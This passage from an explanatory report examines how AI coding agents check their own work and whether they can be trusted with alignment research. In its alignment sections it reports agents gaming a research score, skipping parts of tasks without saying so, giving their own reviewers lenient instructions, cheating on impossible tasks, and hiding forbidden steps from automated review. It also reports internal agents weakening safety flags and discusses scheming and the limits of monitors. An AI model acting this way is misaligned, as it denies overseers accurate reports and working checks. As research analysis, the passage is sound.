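| Share in which erosion increased | 53% | 77% |

They also estimate that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That comparison is less reliable, because each agent step adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is a saved change that might fix a single line. The levels of erosion are easier to compare, though the agents' programs were small and new, and many of the human projects were mature.

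Data from companies are harder to interpret. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 figures from Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request more than tripled. The agents' code may have been worse, but teams may also have reviewed it less carefully or changed in other ways.

### Has the gap shrunk with stronger models?

Stronger models generally write better code, but it is less clear that the gap between test scores and code quality is shrinking. In SpecBench, models with higher general ability had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. In METR's March study, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Yet across all five models, maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap is growing. METR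 considers this weak evidence. When it left out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

SlopCodeBench covers several generations from two companies:

| Model | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
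| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's newer models wrote cleaner code, but Anthropic's did not. Code quality does not automatically improve with each generation of models, so AI developers may have to train for it.

FrontierCode has the most recent results. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in June, and by October Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. If both scores cover the same tasks, that is a gain of 20 points in under five months. The rules may also have become stricter, since version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

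Such scores can show that agents write more acceptable code, but they can't show that the gap has shrunk without a separate test-only score for the same solutions. Models with similar scores can also perform very differently under higher standards. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were 7 points apart on version 1.1 but 19 points apart on version 2.0.

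## Can an agent make its own oracle?

An agent can write tests that catch many of its mistakes. But if it misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and incorrect code will pass them. An agent's own checks are most reliable when the right answer comes from a source other than the agent, such as an existing program, a published standard or a user.

### How one agent tested its own operating system

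The Claude agent that wrote TinyMonOS, Monperrus's small operating system, ran its own test scripts 125 times, and 23 runs failed. The scripts compared the system's behaviour with expected outputs throughout the project, and the agent added other kinds of check at different stages.

One script started the operating system in an emulator (a program that imitates a whole computer), typed commands and compared the printed text with what the agent expected. A faster script compiled 16 small programs and checked each one's exit code. The agent used the faster script while working and the slower one to confirm the result.

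The agent could use GCC and other existing tools as references while they still built the system. Its own compiler accepts only a simplified form of C, so the agent had to rewrite the operating system's code to suit it. It did this while GCC was still compiling the code, so a new failure could be traced to the rewriting rather than to the new compiler. The agent also compared its linker's output, byte for byte, with that of an existing tool. Fourteen of the 23 failed runs came when the agent switched the build to its own tools.

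After the switch, the agent used the fixed-point check. GCC built generation 1 of the agent's assembler, compiler and linker. Generation 1 then built generation 2, and generation 2 built generation 3, which had to match generation 2 exactly.

Generations 1 and 2 can differ even if both are correct, because GCC and the agent's compiler may choose different instructions. But both come from the same source code, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same file. If generations 2 and 3 differ, the agent's tools have probably mistranslated their own source. Because GCC built generation 1, the check is still partly a comparison with GCC.

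If generations 2 and 3 match, the result is stable but may still be wrong, because a mistake in the source code carries into every generation. The agent's compiler once had no rule for the backspace character and read it as the letter b. This fault cannot make generations 2 and 3 differ if the compiler's own source never uses that character. The test of the whole operating system caught it when the script typed "build" and got back "uild", because each b acted as a backspace.

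### Faults in the system and faults in its tests

The session record lists 113 faults in the product, 12 in the agent's tests and related scripts, and 2 in the computing environment. A check that only looks for error messages would have missed the 45 product faults that produced none. In one of them, adding two whole numbers in the scripting language returned 0, so a loop that should have counted upwards never ended.

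Monperrus concludes that an agent is only as good as its oracles. The data partly support this. Running the test scripts gave the first sign of only 25 of the 127 faults. Build errors exposed 40 of the product faults, and the agent found another 34 by reading the code, usually while investigating a nearby failure. The tests therefore helped the agent decide where to look even when they did not expose the fault.

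An agent's own test can pass even when its code has a bug. The agent's assembler dropped the constant from one form of the multiply instruction. Programs find an item in an array by multiplying the item's number by the size of each item in memory, so they calculated the wrong location. The agent's test still passed because it wrote and read its own arrays, using the same wrong location both times. For example, if an item belonged 8 bytes from the start of an array but the program calculated 12, it would store the value at byte 12 and later find it there.

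The agent found the fault only when one of its programs read a list of file names that the Linux kernel had written. Linux had put the names in the right place, but the program looked in the wrong one and could not open its input file. The agent fixed the multiplication but never strengthened the test that had missed the fault.

Other faults in the tests were simpler. One test never ran because the agent had not recorded its expected result. Some commands printed a success message even though an earlier step had failed. Another script waited for a startup message that the emulator had already discarded, so it reported a problem on a healthy machine. The agent read the output closely and noticed the tests that wrongly passed and the one that never ran. No oracle caught them, although planting a fault would also have exposed a test that could not fail.

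Monperrus gave little technical advice, and half of his 28 prompts were three words or fewer, such as "go". But just after the agent finished its final check of the operating system, he tried it and reported that nothing appeared when he typed. The experiment was also a single session with one model, so it shows that an agent can build such a system with mostly self-made oracles, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed.

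### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose an agent is writing the date parser and wrongly assumes that dates are in American format. Its code reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, and its test checks for 4 March, so the test passes. Any other test based on the same assumption would pass too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to game the tests. A second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the same misreading, for example from the first agent's code or notes. Even without contact, two agents running the same model may misread the request in the same way.

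Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's faulty code affects its tests. They had five models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept the solutions that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the reference tests. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote from the task description alone. Telling the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

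Writing the tests first helped considerably, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The study deliberately used hard-to-detect faults and mostly small models, so the rates do not apply directly to leading agents. The direction of the effect fits a separate experiment in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026). When models saw faulty code, 3.8% of the tests they wrote passed on that code but failed on the corrected version, so they would reject the fix. Only 3.0% did the opposite and exposed the bug.

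A failed test can also mislead an agent, because either the code or the test may be wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could change correct code to satisfy a mistaken test, or discard a good test to suit faulty code. But in most of the failures it analysed, the agent's own tests passed and the project's held-out tests failed.

Newer models have this problem too. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with chains of programming requests, agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but these tests barely reduced the chance that a mistake remained. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, models including GPT-6 Astra were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

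### Do independently written programs fail independently?

If two authors never made the same mistake, comparing their programs would be an excellent oracle. Suppose each program fails on a share p of inputs. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the programs fail on exactly the same inputs. When p is 1%, independent programs both fail on 0.01% of inputs. At a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 0.31%, so when one program fails, the other fails on the same input about 31% of the time instead of 1%. If both give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error.

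The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

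Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But the programs' failures overlapped. On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame, since they had refined them after an earlier experiment. They suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so programs that pass their tests would have more faults in common. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how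 programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the initial tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Students | AI agents |
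| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

Among the 21 agent-written versions with any failures, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those pairs, the two versions came from different agent systems. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

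Comparing versions was still useful. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three versions and took the majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. But much of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad versions. When two of the three shared the circle mistake, the majority answer was wrong.

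Both experiments used the same short specification, so the amount of overlap could differ for other programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Among solutions that passed basic tests, 88% were fully correct on average, while majority votes among five were correct 91% of the time. That gain is 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

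Changing the prompt barely affected whether programs failed together, and changing the programming language had only a modest effect. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows, where a second check would be most useful. These models were mostly small or old, and the strongest ones made more distinctive mistakes. Still, the results suggest that an agent should use a different model to check its work, and that even then the errors will not be independent.

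### What agents' tests check in practice

A test file is useful as an oracle only if it checks the code's results. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes that five coding agents had made to test files in public projects. In 80.2% of them, the added code had no explicit check of the result or only a weak one, such as confirming that a function returned something. Such a test could call the date parser, receive 4 March for 3 April and still pass.

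The 80.2% probably overstates the problem. The researchers looked only at the lines an agent added, so they missed any good checks already in the file. They also counted a test as weak if it checked only whether a result was true or false, even when the function being tested can return nothing else, such as one that checks for leap years. Newly created files have no earlier checks to miss, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex supplied about two thirds of the pull requests, so it had a large effect on the overall figure.

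The data end in July 2025, and newer agents may write better tests. Banik and colleagues also did not apply their categories to human-written tests, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. A check that is strong by their definition can still be wrong, because a test that expects exactly 4 March counts as strong even if the correct date is 3 April.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* found that the tests agents write while fixing a fault contain substantially more print statements than automatic checks. Printing a value shows the agent what its program does, but the agent must still judge whether the value is right, and it may rely on the same mistaken assumption it made when writing the code. More than half of the automatic checks required one exact value, which the agent also had to know in advance.

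Agents can also test at the wrong level. In the Microsoft data-table experiment, the tests they wrote never clicked or dragged anything in a browser.

### What an expert still had to supply

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project in which agents wrote most of the checks but a person decided what many of them should be. One of the researchers, an experienced software engineer, spent 12 weeks using Claude to build a system that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. He read almost none of the code. The product has about 420,000 lines, supported by 1.16 million lines of tests, other automatic checks, instructions and tools.

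The engineer set the goals, the overall design and the standards for accepting work. He also decided whether a failure was a single mistake or a sign that the project lacked a rule. For example, he first had agents inspect the whole program for violations of its design, but the program became too large for an agent to read at once, and the inspections were expensive and inconsistent. He replaced them with a formal description of the program's parts, which ordinary software could use to check for violations.

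Existing accessibility checkers were incomplete oracles. Users reported documents that passed the checkers but had lost part of their meaning. A checker can easily confirm that a picture has a text description, but it is much harder to confirm that the description tells a blind student what the picture shows. The engineer switched to custom checks based on the accessibility standard itself. The agents could then run these checks on every document, but users and an expert had to show that they were needed.

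The case is persuasive evidence of where the engineer's effort went, but weak evidence of the quality of the result. It involved one person, who also led the analysis of his own notes. The paper reports no outside review of the code and does not compare the project with one in which an agent had to design all the checks alone.

Davis and colleagues also report that the division of work changed during the project. At first, Claude did not suggest new rules or checks in response to failures, but it began to propose plausible ones as the code filled with examples. The engineer later applied the same lessons to two smaller projects. Both started faster, but new kinds of failure appeared that the existing checks did not cover.

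## Can agents be trusted with alignment research?

Agents can already do useful alignment research when a program can score the results. There is much less reason to rely on their conclusions when only expert judgement can check the work, as is the case for some of the most important questions about AI safety.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. It covers training methods, tests for bad behaviour, tools for examining what happens inside a model, and arguments about whether a model is safe to release. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be a huge amount of this work to do in a short time, and that human researchers are too few and too slow to do it alone. If agents speed up research on making AI more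 capable but not on making it safe, safety research will fall behind.

### What could detect a wrong result?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge "number go up" work by a measurement. For example, an agent might try to reduce how often a model agrees with users' mistakes. A program can measure that rate on a fixed set of questions, and a second test on new questions would show whether the agent had merely tuned the model to the first set.

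Ordinary experimental science also produces measurements, but researchers have to interpret them. Suppose they find a pattern of activity inside a model that appears whenever the model lies. The pattern might represent lying, or only the topics the test covered. No single score is enough to tell which explanation is right, but the two make different predictions, so another team can check whether the pattern also appears when the model lies about other topics.

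Conceptual research lacks both strong experimental feedback and formal proof. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals for supervising AIs by having them debate each other, and companies' overall safety plans. If a plan rests on a false assumption about how a future AI will behave, a critic has to notice the assumption before that AI exists. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging this kind of work, because disagreements in areas such as philosophy and futurism persist for so long.

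One project can involve all three kinds of judgement. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves how often a model lies:

| Question | Kind of work | What could detect a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model lie half as often on the test? | Improving a number | A program that repeats the test with fresh questions |
| Did it become more honest, or learn to recognise the test? | Experimental science | Another team that tries different situations |
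| Would the method work on a far more capable model that could hide its lies? | Conceptual | Critics who spot a bad assumption, until such a model exists |

Questions can also move between these rows. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI almost entirely in theory, but can now test some of those ideas on real models.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on an alignment problem that a program can score. If AIs become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers imitate this with two models. A weak model, standing in for people, labels training examples and makes some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to end up knowing more than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success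 by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model scores 60% when trained without correct labels, and a PGR of 1 means it still scores 80%.

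The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. With the figures in the example, those scores correspond to about 65% and 79% of answers right.

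The comparison favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods instead of tuning old ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could in effect practise on the final test. Results on new datasets are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

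Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues describe had reached 0.78 on the original task. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

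- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On code questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither model's judgement.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
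- Agents changed one answer at a time and resubmitted the whole set. If the score rose, the new answer was correct.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. A standard held-out test would have missed some of them, because on maths and code the shortcuts also worked on the separate test questions. To catch those, people had to look at how the methods worked. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them.

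### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

Anthropic's follow-up in August used Claude Opus 4.8 and covered ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave each failure to five agents, which trained a small model to do better on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

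share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that helped on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

In the reported runs, the agents closed from 26% of the gap (for telling users what they want to hear) to 96% (for reward hacking). The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, particularly because the researchers did not use the simulated conversations to choose which methods to report.

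On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but this comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The 85% comes from the best of many attempts in each run, more than 150 in one of them, while the 20% is the average of single ideas that the human researchers could not revise after seeing a result. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

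In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It worked directly on the production model, which avoided the problem seen in April, when a method from small models failed to transfer to a production model. But Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

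In both experiments, people chose the problem and built the measure before the agents started. Better scores on the deception benchmarks mean that a model deceives less in the situations those benchmarks contain, but someone still has to judge whether those are the situations that matter.

### Do agents do best where checking is easiest?

Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) do not fit well with the rule that the Anthropic experiments might suggest, that agents succeed at research in proportion to how easily someone can check it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks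 that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

If being able to check the work were decisive, we might expect agents to do better on serving code than on training runs. An agent can compare the new serving code's output with the old code's and time both, as GitHub's engineers did with the Copilot runtime, but a problem it misses in a training run may not be noticed until days later, if ever.

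The tasks also differ in other ways, however. Serving code may have to run quickly across many machines, which makes it hard to write and expensive to test realistically. Monitoring may need few new ideas, since an agent can compare today's measurements with those from earlier runs. Success at monitoring also depends on how often problems occur. If nine runs in ten have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90% of the time.

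Two kinds of task are too few to establish a pattern, and the figures cover AI research in general, not alignment research. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. The gap between OpenAI's internal tasks and METR's more verifiable ones suggests that being able to check the work matters, although Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

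### Greenblatt's experience with work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work on two large software projects whose results were easy to check. But in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that on research and other hard-to-check work, the agents oversold what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Their poor judgement also held back his small safety projects.

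In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and run some further tests. The reversal curse is a tendency of language models that learn "A is B" to miss that B is A. The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project and did not mention this in its report. The skipped parts were typically harder or not easily checked by a program. When Greenblatt asks an agent in this situation whether it completed the full instructions, it usually answers immediately that it did not.

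A second agent can review the work, and Greenblatt finds that this helps. But agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact form of cheating. Runs in which agents cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. Choosing the run with the best review could therefore mean choosing a worse run, much as the search program in SpecBench picked the fake C compiler.

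Greenblatt says the agents often seemed barely to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program is little help. He suspects that training caused much of this. If graders cannot tell whether difficult work is correct, training rewards whatever looks correct to them.

These are one researcher's observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were current in early 2026. He also gave agents unusually difficult tasks and had them work independently for unusually long periods. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought they would very probably persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the answer.

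Measurements on later models cover only parts of this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. An impossible task leaves an agent no honest way to pass, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of Opus 4.8 working on the ten alignment failures. Those agents had a measurable goal they could make honest progress towards, and they knew that a monitor had to approve their code.

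None of these rates measures how carefully an agent reasons about an open research question. The closest recent evidence is less formal and comes from interviews for OpenAI's November report. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They also said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents' judgement is no longer always poor.

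### Honest error, careless work and deception

An agent might wrongly report that a training method makes a model more honest. Errors like this can have several causes, and a check that detects one cause may miss another.

The agent may have made an honest mistake. For example, it may have run all the tests properly but not noticed that the model could recognise them as tests. Another team can find this mistake by repeating the work with different tests. A second agent can also help, preferably one that runs a different model.

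The work may instead be careless but look good. For example, an agent might run only two of its five assigned tests and write a report implying that it ran them all. Repeating those two tests would confirm their results but wouldn't reveal that the other three were never run. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the report with the record of what the agent did. Researchers can also measure whether agents put in less effort when they have less reason to expect their work to be checked.

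In the worst case, the agent deceives people on purpose. It knows the method only teaches the model to hide its lies, but it reports success because it wants the next model to escape human control. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent "scheming" if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence against scheming, since a capable schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Researchers need evidence about the agent's aims, for example from its written reasoning, its internal activity, or situations where it has reason to believe sabotage would go unnoticed.

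Knowing what an agent did is not enough to tell why it did it. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues caught had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that their method would pass the automated review. They were deceptive in order to get a higher score, which doesn't show that they had any aim beyond the task. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies, and he attributes their misleading reports mainly to habits from training, not to sabotage. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October on two internal agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

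In Anthropic's August study, Opus 4.8 acted as both researcher and monitor, so the monitor could have the same weaknesses as the researcher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts at it still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

### Why missing ground truth could make delegation unsafe

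Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that delegating alignment research could end in disaster even if no agent is scheming. They consider a plan in which agents help to establish that the next, more capable generation of agents is safe. That generation then does the same for its successor, and people do less of the work each time. At every stage, someone has to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming. The argument has four steps:

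1. Nobody can safely measure whether a very capable model would cause serious harm, because that would mean giving it the chance. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what the stand-ins reveal about the real danger is a judgement without an answer key, and people make systematic mistakes in such judgements.
3. Some errors will therefore survive review. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
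4. In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures expose old mistakes. In alignment, the failure that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

The estimate can be badly wrong even if every piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but share an assumption. To put numbers on it, suppose that scheming starts at even odds and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the odds remain even. The probability is then

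0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, because copies of one model have the same training and can produce far more research than people can read carefully. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might leave a file named `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can see it and learn that it is being tested. Eventually, the agents' arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

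These are reasons for concern, but nobody has shown that reviewers miss more errors in agents' alignment research than in people's. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. Some features of agents also help reviewers. For example, Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every failed experiment by default, while people usually publish only what worked.

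### How strong are the replies?

Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, is more optimistic, partly because so much alignment research is experimental. The essay's goal is to first build an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Carlsmith thinks reaching this point mostly requires more of the experimental work researchers already do, and that people could probably supply the ideas no experiment can test.

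Anthropic's results support part of this, since agents made progress on measurable problems. But Bowkis and colleagues object that tasks that seem clear-cut contain many small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to make a situation realistic and what an ambiguous response means. Carlsmith also accepts that combining experimental results into a verdict on safety is partly conceptual work. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how much of that judgement agents would have to supply before there was good reason to trust them with it.

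A second reason for optimism is that scientists have never needed a perfect oracle to make progress. Physicists and biologists judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether its interpretation fits other results, and over time they have mostly agreed. Besides, anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment without AI already assumes that people can recognise good alignment research.

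That assumption covers research by people, though. Carlsmith points out that we usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the work well, which makes up for some of what we can't check in the result. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the same trust would have been misplaced with agents in early 2026. He says he would consider a human colleague who behaved like them "pathologically dishonest". The scientific record is also mixed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Being wrong for decades did them little harm, but researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may not have that long to correct the mistake.

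The harm an error does matters as much as how often errors happen. A mistake that makes a safe model look dangerous wastes the developer's time, but one that makes a dangerous model look safe may go unnoticed before release. People can accept much weaker evidence from an agent that is choosing which experiment to run next than from one that is helping to decide whether to release a model.

Commercial pressure may solve some of the problem. Companies that want agents to develop medicines or business strategies also need to evaluate work that can't be scored quickly, and alignment researchers could borrow their methods. Carlsmith warns that these methods might come too late if AI research speeds up first. AI research may already be speeding up. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged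 that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the failures that are hardest to measure.

Carlsmith's most promising reply is that agents can help people become better judges. Automated researchers could run many experiments on ways to supervise AI, tools for reading a model's internal activity, and how behaviour in easily checked situations carries over to others. For example, when non-experts judge a debate between two AIs about a question whose answer experts know, researchers can measure whether the debate led the non-experts to the right answer. Agents could test hundreds of variations on this setup. Anthropic similarly hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to assess work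 that is harder to verify. But designing the evaluations also takes judgement, and Newsroom America reports that the judgement of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 has only recently reached a borderline standard.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that this approach has a gap because success on questions with known answers does not guarantee success on questions without them. Researchers can't measure the difference directly if they can't grade the second kind. Debate and similar methods break a large question into smaller ones, but some of these still require judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same assumptions. Without a way to score the result, Anthropic's researchers would not have learned that their April method failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4.

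## How can agents be evaluated on tasks that have no oracle?

Nobody can grade a task that has no oracle at all, because a grader needs some way to tell right from wrong. Evaluators can get around this by arranging to know something the agent doesn't. They can hide an answer key, wait for a result that nobody has yet, or plant a fault and see whether the agent finds it. When none of these is possible, they must rely on expert judgement and need to know how often the experts are wrong.

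Graders are hard to build even for ordinary tasks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents write graders. It points out that when a grader is being written, there are no attempts to grade and no labels showing which attempts are correct. The grader therefore can't be tested on examples, as a new program normally would be, and it may accept bad work without anyone noticing.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, names three qualities of a good verifier. It is scalable if people can use it cheaply many times, faithful if it reflects what the user really wanted, and robust if its judgements stay reliable when a capable model is trying to score well. According to the Qwen team, each of the usual verifiers has only two of the three:

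| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover only a thin layer of what the user wanted | Relatively |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen team was considering training, where a verifier must score a very large number of attempts. An evaluator who needs only a few hundred judgements can often afford experts. The table's ratings of AI judges also seem generous. When the team built a judge to check whether the tests for a coding task matched its instructions, people agreed with 76% of its approvals, and it approved 87% of the tasks that people had approved. Those figures come from the version with the best overall score, which was given the correct solution, and no such solution is available for an open research question.

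### Hide the oracle from the agent

The evaluator starts with a task that has a good oracle and withholds everything the agent could use to check its work, including the tests, the reference program and any copies online. The agent works from a written description, and the evaluator checks the result against the oracle only after the agent says it has finished. ProgramBench is a partial example, since its agents get no tests but can still run the original program.

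A model may have learned a public test suite's expected outputs in training, so hiding the suite is not enough. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, therefore also grades them on altered versions of public tests. For software that runs the Ethereum blockchain, it changes the account balances and computation limits so that the agent has never seen the right outputs. The grader also rebuilds each program from source and prevents it from reading the answers while it runs.

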